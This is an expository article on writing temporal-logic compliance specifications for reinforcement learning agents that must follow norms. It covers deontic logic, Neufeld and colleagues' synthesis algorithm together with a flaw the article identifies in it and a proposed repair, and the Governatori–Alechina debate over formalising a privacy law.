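# The limits of compliance specifications for AI agents that must follow norms

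## Norms, learning agents and temporal logic

A norm is a rule that makes some conduct obligatory, forbidden or permitted, and that an agent can break. "Stop at a red light" is a legal norm; others are moral or merely customary. Human drivers learn the rule from instruction and mostly obey it. A self-driving car that learns by trial and error gets no such instruction, so its engineers need to build the rule into its training. They can write it as a formula of temporal logic, a formal language for describing how things unfold over time, and train the car to make the formula true. *On Normative Reinforcement Learning via Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Neufeld, Bartocci and Ciabattoni, 2022) introduced the term "compliance specification" for a formula that is true of exactly those runs of an agent in which it violates no norm. How much of a norm such a formula can capture depends on how these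 agents learn, what temporal logic can describe, and what sort of rule a norm is.

### Learning from reward

In reinforcement learning, an agent in some state takes an action, moves to a new state and receives a reward, which is a number and may be negative. It repeats this many thousands of times and gradually comes to prefer actions that bring more reward. The usual mathematical model is the Markov decision process, which *Deontically Constrained Policy Improvement in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025) describes as the most widely used one for agents that act under uncertainty. It consists of sets of states and actions, a reward function R(s, a), and a function P(s, a, s′) that gives the probability of moving from state s to state s′ after action a. For example, a car that brakes on ice might stop with probability 0.7 and slide over the line with probability 0.3. These probabilities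 depend only on the present state and action, not on how the car got there.

A policy tells the agent which action to take in each state. Its value is the total reward the agent can expect from following it, where a reward that arrives t steps from now is multiplied by γᵗ, for a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. Suppose the car at the red light earns 10 points for reaching its destination and nothing for anything else, with γ = 0.9. If it runs the light, it arrives in three steps, and the arrival is worth 10 × 0.9³, or about 7.3. If it waits two steps for green, it arrives in five, and the arrival is worth 10 × 0.9⁵, or about 5.9. The optimal policy therefore runs the light, even though training has worked correctly, because the norm is not part of the reward.

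Subtracting points for running red lights may work when there is only one rule and the environment is small. Neufeld and colleagues object that this approach does not scale, because in a large environment with a complex normative system (a set of norms that apply together), somebody has to find every kind of bad conduct and assign it a penalty by hand. They add that the resulting table of numbers does not show which rule each penalty enforces.

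Most experiments in this field use Q-learning. The agent starts without knowing P or R. It keeps an estimate of the discounted future reward for each state-action pair, and after every step it moves that estimate slightly towards the reward just received plus γ times the highest estimate in the new state. Once trained, it picks the action with the highest estimate.

Logical formulas describe states through labels. A label is a basic proposition, such as "at a red light", that is true or false of each state. A labelled Markov decision process is an ordinary one with a function that assigns a set of labels to every state. The truth of a formula depends only on these labels, so two states with the same labels count as the same state in the logic, however different they look to the car's cameras.

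### Temporal logic on a five-step run

Linear temporal logic (LTL) adds a few operators about time to "not" (¬), "and" (∧) and "if … then" (→). It describes single runs, where a run is the sequence of an agent's states and actions. For example, in one short run, a car meets a red light, waits, drives on and parks.

| Label | Step 0 | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| red | no | yes | yes | no | no |
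| stopped | no | yes | yes | no | yes |
| arrived | no | no | no | no | yes |

X means "next", so X red is true at step 0 because the light is red at step 1. F means "eventually", and F arrived is also true at step 0. G means "always", and G(red → stopped) is true of this run because at each of the five steps either the light is not red or the car is stopped. U means "until". For p U q to be true, q must come true at some step, and p must hold at every step before it. The formula stopped U ¬red is true at step 1 because the car is stopped at steps 1 and 2 and the light is no longer red at step 3. If the light had stayed red forever, the formula would have been false however long the car waited, because U requires its second condition to come true.

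If the car creeps forward at step 2, X red and F arrived are still true at step 0, but G(red → stopped) is false. It stays false however carefully the car drives at steps 3 and 4.

LTL is defined over infinite runs, so the parked car is treated as repeating step 4 forever. Training episodes end, and LTLf is a version of LTL for such finite runs. The two differ mostly at the last step. In LTLf, both X stopped and X ¬stopped are false at step 4 because there is no step 5. De Giacomo, Iocchi and colleagues (2018), in *Foundations for Restraining Bolts*, therefore also use a "weak next", which is true at the last step whatever formula it is applied to.

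Because outcomes depend partly on chance, one policy can produce many different runs, and the usual aim is a policy that makes the formula true with the highest possible probability. *Certified Reinforcement Learning with Logic Guidance* (Hasanbeig, Abate and Kroening, 2019) adopts a weak definition of "satisfies", under which a policy satisfies a formula if this probability is above zero, though the paper's algorithm then maximises the probability.

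An obstacle to training an agent this way is that a policy chooses actions based only on the present state, while many rules depend on the past. De Giacomo and colleagues give the example of a robot that serves drinks and snacks at a party and must give every guest exactly one of each. Whether it should hand Anna a drink depends on whether she has already had one, but the robot's own state (where it stands and what it holds) doesn't record that.

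The remedy is a finite automaton, which reads the labels step by step and changes its own state in response. For "exactly one drink for Anna" it needs three states: none so far, one, and more than one. It starts in the first, moves to the second when Anna receives a drink, and moves to the third if she receives another. It accepts the run if it is in the second state when the party ends. Every LTLf formula has an automaton that accepts exactly the runs that satisfy the formula. One then pairs the robot's state with the automaton's. If the robot distinguishes 20 situations, the combined process has 20 × 3 = 60 states, and "by the bar, Anna not yet served" is a different state from "by the bar, Anna served". Because the combined state records the relevant history, Q-learning works as before. De Giacomo and colleagues stress that the agent has to see the automaton's state, since otherwise it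 could not act differently at different stages.

Infinite runs need a different type of automaton, which accepts a run according to the states it visits infinitely often, but the pairing is the same. Hasanbeig and colleagues describe it as adding an extra dimension to the state space. In the worst case, the automaton's size is doubly exponential in the length of the formula, and with several formulas the numbers of states multiply. Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan (2025), in *Combining MORL with Restraining Bolts to Learn Normative Behaviour*, consider this manageable for many if not most norms, because their formulas have few temporal operators and little nesting.

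Some systems use the formula as a filter on the agent's choices. This is called shielding: a separate component estimates, for each state, how likely each action is to lead to a violation, and blocks the risky ones. It suits safety properties, which in the ordinary sense are those that a run can only fail at some definite step, as with G(red → stopped). (Neufeld, Bartocci and Ciabattoni use "safety fragment" more loosely, for all formulas without U as a basic operator. That lets in F arrived, which no finite stretch of an infinite run could ever refute.)

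### Kinds of norm

Deontic logic is the study of reasoning about norms. Its basic notation for a conditional obligation is O(p|q), which means that p is obligatory whenever q holds. The condition q is the trigger and p the target, so the red-light rule is O(stopped|red). When the light is red, we can infer the plain obligation O(stopped) from the conditional rule, a step known as factual detachment. *A Simple Doxastic Deontic Logic for Norm-Guided Decision Making* (2026) points out that one respected family of deontic logics, those that rank possible situations from better to worse, has trouble supporting this step, even though it seems obvious.

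A prohibition is an obligation not to do something. Permission is less simple because the word has two meanings. A weak permission is the absence of a prohibition. For example, drivers may whistle at the wheel because no rule forbids it. A strong permission is an explicit grant that makes an exception to a rule otherwise in force, as when the law lets an ambulance on call pass a red light. Neither kind can be violated, so an ambulance driver who stops at the light anyway breaks no rule.

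Other norms define terms. They have the form "X counts as Y in context C" and are common in legal codes. *Norm Compliance for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Neufeld, 2023) gives the example of a hospital where violating patient privacy is forbidden and opening a certain file counts as violating patient privacy. Without the second norm, someone who opens the file has done nothing wrong, because "opened the file" and "violated privacy" are then unconnected propositions. Philosophers distinguish brute facts (the file is open) from institutional facts (privacy has been violated), and norms of this kind let us infer institutional facts from brute facts.

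Obligations also differ in their timing. The table follows Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan's division. Its last column gives each type's violation specification, a formula that becomes true when the agent violates the norm. As before, q is the trigger and p is the target; d is the deadline.

| Type | Example | True when the agent violates it |
|---|---|---|
| Punctual | Wear a helmet whenever you cycle | F(q ∧ ¬p) |
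| Maintenance | Once the light is red, stay behind the line until it is green | F(q ∧ (¬d U ¬p)) |
| Achievement | Once you leave home, reach the market before sundown | F(q ∧ (¬p U d)) |

The formulas settle cases that the English leaves open. Under the maintenance formula, a car that is over the line at the step when the light turns green has still violated the norm. Under the achievement formula, a traveller who arrives at the step when the sun goes down is too late, but if the sun never sets during the run, there is no violation. The 2022 paper and Neufeld's dissertation use "maintenance obligation" differently, for the helmet type, which the 2025 paper calls punctual.

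### A rule and its exception

Strong permissions call for a logic in which new information can withdraw a conclusion. Ordinary logic never does that: whatever follows from some premises still follows when one adds more. Defeasible deontic logic was built for the other case. It works with facts and rules, and a typical rule looks like this:

red ⇒O stopped

It reads "if the light is red, then normally it is obligatory to be stopped". Given the fact red, the logic yields O(stopped). The ambulance's exception takes the form of a defeater, a rule that can block a conclusion but cannot establish one:

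emergency ⇝O ¬stopped

Given both red and emergency, O(stopped) no longer follows. An obligation to drive on does not follow either, which is correct because the driver is only permitted to do so. If a police officer waves the traffic through, the exception is itself an obligation, so it is written as an ordinary rule with the opposite conclusion, together with a statement that it is superior to the first rule. Without that statement, the two rules block each other and the logic yields neither obligation.

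To prove a conclusion, one needs a rule that supports it and whose conditions hold. One must also answer every rule for the opposite conclusion, by showing either that its conditions fail or that a stronger rule defeats it. All the conclusions can be computed in time proportional to the size of the set of facts and rules, and the theorem prover SPINdle does this. Neufeld chose the logic largely because it has a usable prover, which few deontic logics do. The thesis *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026), which uses the notation of logic programming, defines a defeated norm in much the same way. An obligation is defeated when another norm permits the opposite under a condition that can be inferred from what is known.

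### The merchant game

Much of the testing has used a small computer game that Neufeld, Bartocci and Ciabattoni built for their 2022 paper. A merchant crosses a forest, laid out as a grid of cells, to reach a market on the far side. Some cells contain a tree or a rock. The extract action turns a tree into wood or a rock into ore, and the pickup action then adds the material to the merchant's inventory. The merchant earns a reward each time it extracts or picks up material, and another when it delivers its goods to the market.

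Bandits attack the merchant in a few dangerous cells. The merchant can end the attack by fighting or by negotiating, which means unloading its whole inventory for the bandits. It can also try to escape, but in the version used for the experiments this always fails, so the merchant takes damage and the attack continues. The actions are the four compass moves, fight, extract, pickup and unload. The merchant may not step straight back into the cell it has just left, which keeps it moving forward.

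The labels record where the merchant is (at_tree, at_wood, at_danger), what is in the neighbouring cells, what the merchant carries (has_wood, has_ore) and whether bandits are attacking it. Another label, at_collected, is true from the moment the merchant picks something up until it leaves the cell. In this first version, labels apply only to states, not to actions. The 2025 version attaches labels to state-action pairs, so a formula can refer to unload directly. It also adds a label for sundown and a penalty for unloading anywhere but at the market.

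With no norms in force, the trained merchant gathers as much as it can on the way. Neufeld designed most of the norms for these games so that the agent has to give something up to obey them, since norms it could obey without loss would be a poor test. Neufeld also concedes that games this simple leave out complications of a real application.

### Rules that bind when broken

An engineering constraint is a condition on what a machine does, such as that a robot's arm never turns past ninety degrees. If the arm does turn past it, the constraint is false of that run, and the engineer has to fix the arm. A norm describes ideal conduct, which actual conduct may not match, so it still holds when someone violates it. A driver who ran a red light can be fined because she was still obliged to stop when she failed to do so.

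Defeasible deontic logic can represent a violation. Given a red light and a moving car, the prover derives O(stopped) but does not derive stopped, and that combination is the violation. This is not a contradiction, because O(stopped) is about what ought to be the case and stopped is about what is the case. The temporal formula G(red → stopped) is false for the same run.

A violation is not always a sign of bad training, either. The first difficulty that *A Simple Doxastic Deontic Logic for Norm-Guided Decision Making* lists for the field is that full compliance may be impossible. The car on ice is an example, since it slides over the line three times in ten even with its brakes on. The rule about red lights still applies to it when it slides. A violation may also bring other rules into force, called contrary-to-duty obligations. For example, a driver who has scraped a parked car must leave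 her name and number, but only because she has done something she was obliged not to do.

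## What a compliance specification is and how one is built

To train an agent on a norm, an engineer must first settle which runs violate it. Neufeld and colleagues define violation first for single states. A state violates O(p|q) if q is true in it and p is false. A run violates O(p|q) if it contains at least one such state, and complies otherwise. A compliance specification for O(p|q) is an LTL formula φ that is true of exactly the runs that comply with O(p|q).

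The "if and only if" rules out formulas that are too strict or too lax. For the red-light rule, O(stopped|red), the formula G stopped is false of every run that violates the rule, but it is too strict because it is also false of every other run in which the car moves. The formula red → stopped, without the G, is too lax because it applies only to step 0, so it is true of a car that starts on green and runs a red light at step 5.

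A compliance specification for a whole normative system is an LTL formula that is true of exactly those runs in which the agent violates no norm in the system. If the norms don't interact, you can write a formula for each and join them with "and". Exceptions make this harder. Under the definition for a single obligation, an ambulance on call that passes a red light commits a violation, because red is true and stopped is false. Under the definition in Neufeld's dissertation, a state violates a normative system if the system and the facts of the state together yield O(p) for some p that is false. The ambulance's exception blocks O(stopped), so there is no violation.

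These definitions don't guarantee that a compliance specification exists. Neufeld and colleagues conjecture that every obligation and every normative system has one, but they qualify the claim about normative systems because LTL cannot describe every set of runs.

### Formulas for three types of obligation

For a punctual obligation, such as wearing a helmet (p) whenever you cycle (q), the formula follows from the definition. A run complies if it never reaches a state where q is true and p is false, which in LTL is ¬F(q ∧ ¬p). "Not eventually" means the same as "always not", so this is equivalent to G¬(q ∧ ¬p). Since ¬(q ∧ ¬p) is equivalent to q → p, the compliance specification is G(q → p). It describes the runs of an agent that obeys the norm, but doesn't state that p is obligatory.

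Deadlines call for one more operator. Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan, in *Norm Compliance in Reinforcement Learning Agents via Restraining Bolts* (2024), use "release", which has the symbol R. The formula d R p is true if p holds up to and including the first step at which d holds, or forever if d never does. One can define it from "until" as ¬(¬d U ¬p), which means that p never fails unless d has already held at some earlier step. With q as the trigger, p as the target and d as the deadline, the three formulas are these:

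| Type | Compliance specification | What has to happen once q is true |
|---|---|---|
| Punctual | G(q → p) | p holds at the same step |
| Maintenance | G(q → (d R p)) | p holds from that step up to and including the step of the deadline |
| Achievement | G(q → (p R ¬d)) | p holds at some step before the deadline, if the deadline ever comes |

Negating the compliance specifications gives the violation specifications in the earlier table. For maintenance, ¬G(q → (d R p)) becomes F(q ∧ ¬(d R p)), and replacing d R p with its definition turns that into F(q ∧ (¬d U ¬p)).

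The achievement formula depends on exactly when its labels are true. One norm in the 2024 paper requires the merchant, once it is at home, to reach the market before sundown. Its compliance specification is G(at_home → (at_market R ¬sundown)). But in that version of the game, the label sundown is true for as long as the sun is down, not just at the moment it sets. If the merchant is ever at home after dark, the trigger is true and the deadline has already passed, so the formula is false whatever the merchant does next. Narrowing the trigger to at_home ∧ ¬sundown solves the problem.

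### The synthesis algorithm

For a few norms, such formulas can be written by hand. Exceptions can go into the trigger, so "stop at red lights, except in an emergency" becomes O(stopped|red ∧ ¬emergency), with the formula G((red ∧ ¬emergency) → stopped). Neufeld and colleagues call this tedious but not impossible. For a large traffic code, though, a person would have to find every exception to every rule and would probably miss some. They therefore propose an algorithm that generates the formulas automatically from a normative system written in defeasible deontic logic and the set of all the agent's labels.

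1. Pick a set Γ of labels and suppose that these are the ones that are true.
2. Run the theorem prover on Γ and the norms together, and list every p for which it derives O(p).
3. If there is a p on the list that the prover cannot derive as a fact, then some obligation is unmet. Mark Γ as bad.
4. Do this for every possible set of labels, including the empty one.
5. For each bad set Γ = {p₁, …, pₖ}, write the formula G¬(p₁ ∧ … ∧ pₖ), and join all these formulas with "and".

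The result is a single formula, Φ. Neufeld and colleagues state as a theorem that Φ is a compliance specification for the normative system, provided that the norms mention only the agent's labels and terms defined from them. (A second algorithm extends the method to norms about actions.)

A small example is enough to run the algorithm by hand. Suppose that a city bans cars from its bus lanes but lets drivers use them in an emergency:

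⇒O ¬bus_lane

emergency ⇝O bus_lane

The first rule has no condition, so it applies in every state. The second is a defeater, which blocks the conclusion O(¬bus_lane) whenever there is an emergency. With two labels, there are four sets to check.

In the 2022 version, the prover's only input facts are the labels in Γ. If Γ is empty, the prover derives O(¬bus_lane) from the first rule, but it cannot derive ¬bus_lane, because no fact or rule supports it. It would therefore mark a car in the ordinary lane as bad. In the dissertation, Neufeld also adds the negation of every label outside Γ to the facts. With that change, the four checks go as follows.

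| Γ | Facts for the prover | What is obligatory | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| { } | ¬bus_lane, ¬emergency | ¬bus_lane | Met |
| {emergency} | ¬bus_lane, emergency | Nothing | Nothing to meet |
| {bus_lane} | bus_lane, ¬emergency | ¬bus_lane | Unmet, so Γ is bad |
| {bus_lane, emergency} | bus_lane, emergency | Nothing | Nothing to meet |

The only bad set is {bus_lane}, which is correct because a driver breaks the rule only by using the bus lane when there is no emergency.

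### An error in the printed formula

The last step of the algorithm loses the emergency exception. It turns the bad set {bus_lane} into the formula G¬bus_lane, because Φ includes only the labels that are true in a bad set. An ambulance that uses the bus lane in an emergency therefore violates the formula, even though the algorithm has just classed {bus_lane, emergency} as acceptable.

The same thing happens even when the rule has no exception. With the labels red and stopped and the single rule red ⇒O stopped, the only bad set is {red}, so Φ is G¬red. A car that waits at a red light makes this formula false. The algorithm should have produced G(red → stopped), the formula that Neufeld and colleagues themselves give for an obligation of this type.

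Unconditional obligations cause a worse problem. Suppose the only label is belted and the only rule is ⇒O belted (always wear a seat belt). The empty set is bad, since it means the driver has no belt on. But it contains no labels to join with "and", and by convention a conjunction of nothing counts as true. Φ is then "always not true", which no run can satisfy. Every policy therefore has zero probability of satisfying Φ, so an algorithm that looks for the policy with the highest probability has no basis for choosing between them.

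The error is in the second half of the theorem's proof, where Neufeld and colleagues need to show that if Φ is false of a run, the run contains a violation. If Φ is false, some state in the run has all the labels of some bad set. They infer that the state's own set of labels is bad, but the state may have further labels, such as emergency, that make it acceptable. The first half of the proof is sound and shows that Φ is false of every run with a violation, so its only mistakes are ruling out runs that comply. Neither the paper nor the dissertation mentions the gap.

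To repair the formula, one has to name the false labels as well. If p₁, …, pₖ are the labels in a bad set and n₁, …, nₘ are all the others, the formula for that set should be:

G¬(p₁ ∧ … ∧ pₖ ∧ ¬n₁ ∧ … ∧ ¬nₘ)

For the bus lane this gives G¬(bus_lane ∧ ¬emergency), or more simply G(bus_lane → emergency). The red-light rule becomes G(red → stopped) and the seat-belt rule becomes G belted. The proof now works, because a state satisfies the formula inside G¬(...) only if its labels are exactly those of the bad set. The trouble here therefore doesn't come from the limits of LTL, since a correct formula exists and is easy to write.

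The dissertation nearly makes this repair. Neufeld gives the prover the false labels but still leaves them out of the formula, and the proof contains the same faulty step. The code in the appendix collects the bad sets but omits the step that turns them into a formula, so we can't tell from it whether the program had the same error.

The error could easily go unnoticed because it does no harm when every set that contains a bad set is also bad, and this is true of all the published examples for states. In one of them, the norms forbid the merchant to enter dangerous cells. Carrying wood or ore doesn't make entering them permissible, so G¬at_danger is the right formula. In the dissertation's worked example, the lights must be off in an empty room. The labels are on and empty, and the only bad set, {on, empty}, already contains both, so there is no larger set for the formula to forbid by mistake.

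Nobody trained an agent on these formulas. Neufeld and colleagues implemented the synthesis algorithm, but the tool they would have used for shielding was still under development, so they chose by hand the best paths that satisfied the formulas. If they had trained an agent, they would probably have noticed a formula that banned red lights altogether.

### What the computation costs

The algorithm goes through all 2ⁿ subsets of a set of n labels. Each run of the prover takes little compute, but the number of runs is a problem because it grows exponentially with n.

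The merchant game shows how quickly the number of label sets grows. The 2022 version has one label for being under attack, one for having just collected something, one for having wood and one for having ore. Another 25 labels record what is in the merchant's own cell and the four neighbouring cells, with five labels (tree, wood, rock, ore and danger) for each cell. These 29 labels give 2²⁹, or about 537 million, possible sets. At one millisecond per set, the prover would take a little over six days.

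Most of these sets describe situations that can't arise, because a cell in the game holds at most one of tree, wood, rock and ore. Each position therefore has only 5 × 2 = 10 possible combinations of labels instead of 32, which leaves 10⁵ × 2⁴ = 1.6 million sets. The algorithm still takes all subsets, including the impossible ones.

Neufeld suggests a different way to reduce the work, by keeping only the labels that occur in the norms. This is safe because a label that no norm mentions cannot change what the prover derives. The formula that Neufeld and colleagues report for the dangerous cells has four parts, one for each bad set. Just three labels (at_danger, has_wood and has_ore) would give this result, since four of their eight subsets contain at_danger. With all 29 labels there would have been 2²⁸ bad sets, or about 268 million, and the formula would still have been equivalent to G¬at_danger.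 The method helps less when the norms mention more labels. A traffic code refers to speeds, signs, lanes, lights, weather and other vehicles, so there would be far less to leave out.

The algorithm runs only once, before training begins, which makes the computation it requires easier to accept. But if somebody adds or removes a norm, the algorithm has to run again, and whatever enforces the old formula must be set up again.

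Training itself doesn't become much harder as the number of bad sets grows. Each part of the repaired formula has the form "always not this kind of state", so the parts combine into a single formula G(φ), where φ describes a single state and contains no temporal operators. An automaton for such a formula needs only two states, one for "no bad state so far" and one for "a bad state has occurred". Pairing it with the agent's own states at most doubles the number of states.

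### Safety formulas

Neufeld and colleagues place the algorithm's output in their "safety fragment" of LTL, which consists of the formulas without U. In the usual sense, a safety property is one that a run can violate only at a definite step.

Belonging to the U-free fragment neither implies nor follows from being a safety property. The norm that anyone who owes money must eventually pay it back can be written G(owes → F paid). This formula contains no U, so it belongs to the fragment. But it isn't a safety property, because however long a debtor has gone without paying, she could still pay tomorrow. The maintenance formula G(q → (d R p)) is a safety property, because an agent violates it at a definite step, when p fails too early. But release is defined from U, so the formula as written falls outside the fragment.

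The dissertation instead defines safety properties as those that one can write as G(φ). It contrasts them with "guarantee" properties, which have the form F(ψ), such as eventually reaching a goal. This definition is closer to the usual one, but it puts no restriction on φ, so the debt formula still counts as a safety property. A more reliable test is to rewrite the formula until every "not" stands directly before a label. If the result contains neither F nor U, it expresses a safety property, even if it contains X, G or R.

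The choice of definition doesn't affect the synthesis algorithm, because its output has the form G(φ), with φ about a single state, and that is a safety property under any of these definitions. The choice does matter to someone who wants to use a shield. A shield can keep a car out of the bus lane, but it can't enforce the debt norm in the same way, because there is no step at which failing to pay becomes a violation.

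### Exceptions, priorities and defined terms

With the repaired formula, the method copes well with several features of norms that LTL cannot handle by itself. This is because the prover does the normative reasoning first, so LTL only has to record which states the prover found to be bad. The bus lane example shows this for an exception.

Priorities work in the same way. Take the red-light rule and the superior rule that drivers must drive on when a police officer waves them through. The labels are red, stopped and waved, which makes eight sets, and three of them are bad. In {red}, the driver runs the light with no officer there. In {waved, stopped} and {red, waved, stopped}, she ignores the officer. The repaired formula simplifies to:

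G(((red ∧ ¬waved) → stopped) ∧ (waved → ¬stopped))

Without the statement of priority, {red, waved, stopped} would no longer be bad, and a driver waved through a red light could either stop or drive on. A person writing the LTL formula directly would have to work all of this out in advance.

The algorithm saves the most work on norms that define terms. In the dissertation's example about the lights, the obligation is actually to save electricity when the room is empty, and under a further norm, having the lights off counts as saving electricity. The agent has no label for saving electricity and doesn't need one, because the prover derives it from the labels the agent has. One could add norms about heating or computers, or a long chain of definitions, and the algorithm would still reduce them all to a list of bad sets.

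The prover cannot handle deadlines because it checks one state at a time, and a missed deadline only shows over several states. Neufeld leaves deadlines for future work, which would require a deontic logic that deals with time and a way to automate reasoning in that logic. The 2024 deadline formulas are templates that one fills in separately for each norm.

Reducing definitions to bad sets also loses information. The formula G¬(on ∧ empty) doesn't mention electricity or the duty to save it. Someone who inspects it can see what the agent has to avoid, which they couldn't see from a table of penalties, but not which norm requires this or why. Neufeld regards this as a loss of transparency, and Neufeld and colleagues had made much the same complaint about training agents with penalties.

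## Why no formula says that something is obligatory

The formula G(red → stopped) describes what a law-abiding car does at red lights. Whether it also expresses that the car ought to stop is a separate question. Neufeld and colleagues distinguish two senses of "representing a norm in LTL". An explicit representation would be an LTL operator that behaves like "it is obligatory that" in deontic logic. An implicit representation, such as a compliance specification, is a formula that describes the runs without violations. Neufeld and colleagues argue that explicit representation is impossible, while implicit representation works within limits. Both ideas go back to a dispute about an imaginary privacy law.

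### A privacy law with three sections

To test whether LTL can express real legal norms, Governatori (2014), in *Thou Shalt is not You Will*, invented a Privacy Act whose logical structure he took from Australian legislation. In slightly shortened form, its three sections are:

1. Collecting personal information is forbidden, unless a court order authorises it.
2. Destroying illegally collected personal information before accessing it is a defence against the illegal collection.
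3. Collecting medical information is forbidden, unless the collector is permitted to collect personal information.

The Act defines the two kinds of information so that they don't overlap.

Suppose a firm without a court order collects personal and medical information at the same time, then notices its mistake and destroys the personal information unread. Section 2 excuses the illegal collection of personal information but doesn't permit it. Since the firm was never permitted to collect personal information, the exception in section 3 doesn't apply, and collecting the medical information was illegal. Governatori put the case to about a dozen legal professionals, including high court judges and law professors, and they all agreed. He concedes that only a court, or another body with the power to interpret such an Act, could truly confirm this conclusion.

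Four labels are enough to describe the possible situations: order (a court order is in force), personal (the firm collects personal information), medical (the firm collects medical information), and destroyed (the firm destroys the personal information unread).

| order | personal | destroyed | medical | Status under the Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | either | either | either | Compliant |
| no | no | either | no | Compliant |
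| no | yes | yes | no | Weakly compliant: the firm has compensated for its violation |
| no | yes | no | either | Not compliant |
| no | either | either | yes | Not compliant |

### "Always" for obligatory, "eventually" for permitted

Governatori's translation relies on a resemblance between obligation and permission in deontic logic and the operators G ("always") and F ("eventually") in LTL. In deontic logic, "p is permitted" usually means that there is no obligation to avoid p, or ¬O(¬p). Similarly, F p is equivalent to ¬G¬p in LTL. Most deontic logics also hold that whatever is obligatory is permitted, just as whatever is always true in LTL is eventually true. A prohibition applies at every moment, so G seems a good way to express one. If G stands for obligation, F is the natural choice for permission.

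But G p also implies p, because whatever is always true is true now, whereas an obligation to stop doesn't imply that anybody stops. This causes a problem in Governatori's translation of section 2, where his first version of the condition for destroying the data is G¬personal ∧ personal, meant as "collection is forbidden and the firm collects". In LTL that is a contradiction, because G¬personal means that the firm does not collect now or at any later step. No firm could meet the condition, so the duty to destroy the data would never arise.

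He therefore adds a compensation operator, written ⊗. The formula φ ⊗ ψ is true if φ holds at every step, or if φ fails at some step and ψ holds at that step or a later one. With this operator and the court order built into the conditions, he arrives at four formulas.

| | Formula | What Governatori wants it to express |
|---|---|---|
| N1 | ¬order → (¬personal ⊗ destroyed) | Without an order, collecting personal information is forbidden, but destroying it compensates |
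| N2 | order → F personal | With an order, collecting personal information is permitted |
| N3 | G¬personal → G¬medical | If collecting personal information is forbidden, so is collecting medical information |
| N4 | F personal → F medical | If collecting personal information is permitted, so is collecting medical information |

A firm counts as compliant if all four formulas are true at every step of its run. In Governatori's example there is never a court order. The firm collects both kinds of information at step 1 and destroys the personal information at step 2. N1 is true at steps 0 and 1 because the destruction follows the collection. N2 is true because there is no order. N3 is true because its condition, that the firm never collects personal information, is false. N4 is true because the firm collects both kinds. From step 2 onwards the firm collects nothing, and all four formulas remain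 true. The firm therefore counts as compliant, although all the lawyers considered its run illegal.

Firms that have done nothing wrong can also violate the formulas. N2 requires a firm with a court order to collect personal information at some point, although the Act only permits it to. If the order stays in force forever, the firm has to keep collecting forever, since N2 must be true at every step. A firm that collects personal information under a court order but does not collect medical records violates N4. Governatori notices that N3 and N4 together make F personal and F medical equivalent, but he considers this harmless for his purpose.

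### Describing the runs instead

Alechina, Dastani and Logan (2016), in *Expressibility of Norms in Temporal Logic*, reply that the translation is at fault, not LTL. "Permitted" doesn't mean "will eventually happen". N3 is also wrong, because it restricts the collection of medical information only if the firm never collects personal information, so a firm can escape the restriction by breaking section 1.

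Alechina and colleagues don't look for a temporal counterpart to "forbidden" or "permitted". They write one formula for each class of run (the first is slightly simplified here):

| Class | Formula |
|---|---|
| Fully compliant | G(order ∨ (¬personal ∧ ¬medical)) |
| Weakly compliant | F(¬order ∧ personal) ∧ G((¬order ∧ personal) → F destroyed) ∧ G(¬order → ¬medical) |
| Violating | F(¬order ∧ (medical ∨ (personal ∧ ¬F destroyed))) |

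They state without proof that every run belongs to exactly one class. Some short runs illustrate this. A dash means that none of the labels is true, and nothing happens after step 2.

| Step 0 | Step 1 | Step 2 | Class |
|---|---|---|---|
| order, personal, medical | – | – | Fully compliant |
| personal | destroyed | – | Weakly compliant |
| personal | – | – | Violating |
| personal, medical | destroyed | – | Violating |
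| personal | destroyed | personal | Violating |

The fourth run is Governatori's example moved one step earlier. Its class is now correct, because the firm collected medical information without an order and nothing in the formulas excuses that.

The general claim is also easy to prove. A run is not violating if, at every step without a court order, the firm collects no medical information and, if it collects personal information, destroys it at that step or later. These are the last two conditions in the formula for weak compliance. The first condition is that the firm collects personal information without an order at least once. A run that meets all three is weakly compliant, and one that meets only the last two satisfies the formula for full compliance.

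### One destruction for many collections

The division is complete, but it puts some runs in the wrong class. Suppose a firm without a court order collects a set of personal data at each of steps 0, 1 and 2, and destroys only the last set at step 3. The formula F destroyed is true at all three earlier steps, so the run is weakly compliant even though the firm still has two of the sets. A single act of destruction, however late, compensates for every earlier breach.

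In a footnote, Alechina and colleagues say that a real law would set a time limit, such as the next step. Replacing F destroyed with X destroyed catches this firm, because the firm destroys nothing at step 1. But if the limit is three steps, the firm passes again, since the destruction at step 3 is within three steps of each collection. They also suggest replacing the label destroyed with a condition on the run, ¬read U destroyed, meaning that the firm doesn't read the data before destroying it. That catches a firm that reads the data first, but one destruction still counts for all the sets.

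The problem lies partly in the vocabulary. If each data set had its own labels, the formula G((¬order ∧ personal₁) → F destroyed₁) would require the firm to destroy the first set, and similar formulas would deal with the others. An engineer can do this if she knows the maximum number of data sets in advance. If there is no maximum, the automaton would have to keep track of an unlimited number of sets awaiting destruction, which it can't do with finitely many states. *Linking sanctions to norms in practice* (2022) addresses the same difficulty for norms that an agent can violate repeatedly. It labels each violation with the time it happened, so that every deadline and every repair belongs to a particular violation. LTL has no variables for times, so the paper borrows them from another temporal logic.

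### What the exchange settled

The reply shows that LTL can separate runs that comply with the Privacy Act from runs that don't, at least when the firm collects data only once. Governatori had already allowed for something like this in his conclusion, where he says that his example defeats one particular translation and that one could instead start from all the runs that don't breach the norms. He considered that approach useless for two reasons. People would first have to work out which norms are in force at each point and which runs violate them. And if they derived the formulas from the runs of the system they wanted to check, the system would always pass.

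The second objection doesn't apply to Alechina and colleagues, who derived their formulas from the Act. A system can violate these formulas, and Governatori's firm does.

His first objection is harder to answer. Section 3 makes the ban on collecting medical information depend on whether the firm is permitted to collect personal information. The three formulas leave this connection out and require a court order for collecting either kind of information, because whoever wrote them had already done the legal reasoning. Suppose parliament amends section 1 so that a person's consent also makes it permissible to collect her personal information. A lawyer can infer from section 3 that the firm may now collect her medical information too. The formulas don't support this inference, so somebody has to replace order with (order ∨ consent) everywhere, including in the parts about medical information.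 The synthesis algorithm would save people this work, but only because the theorem prover reasons about the norms before any LTL formula exists.

Governatori also says that the paradox isn't specific to LTL, since it arises in Standard Deontic Logic, the textbook system for reasoning about obligation. A firm that compensates for a violation ends up in a situation that is still legal, though less than ideal. Some logics count an action as permitted if it occurs in at least one legal situation, so they count the illegal collection as permitted. He conjectures that any logic with this account of permission has a version of the paradox. If he is right, the example is better evidence against that account of permission than against temporal logic.

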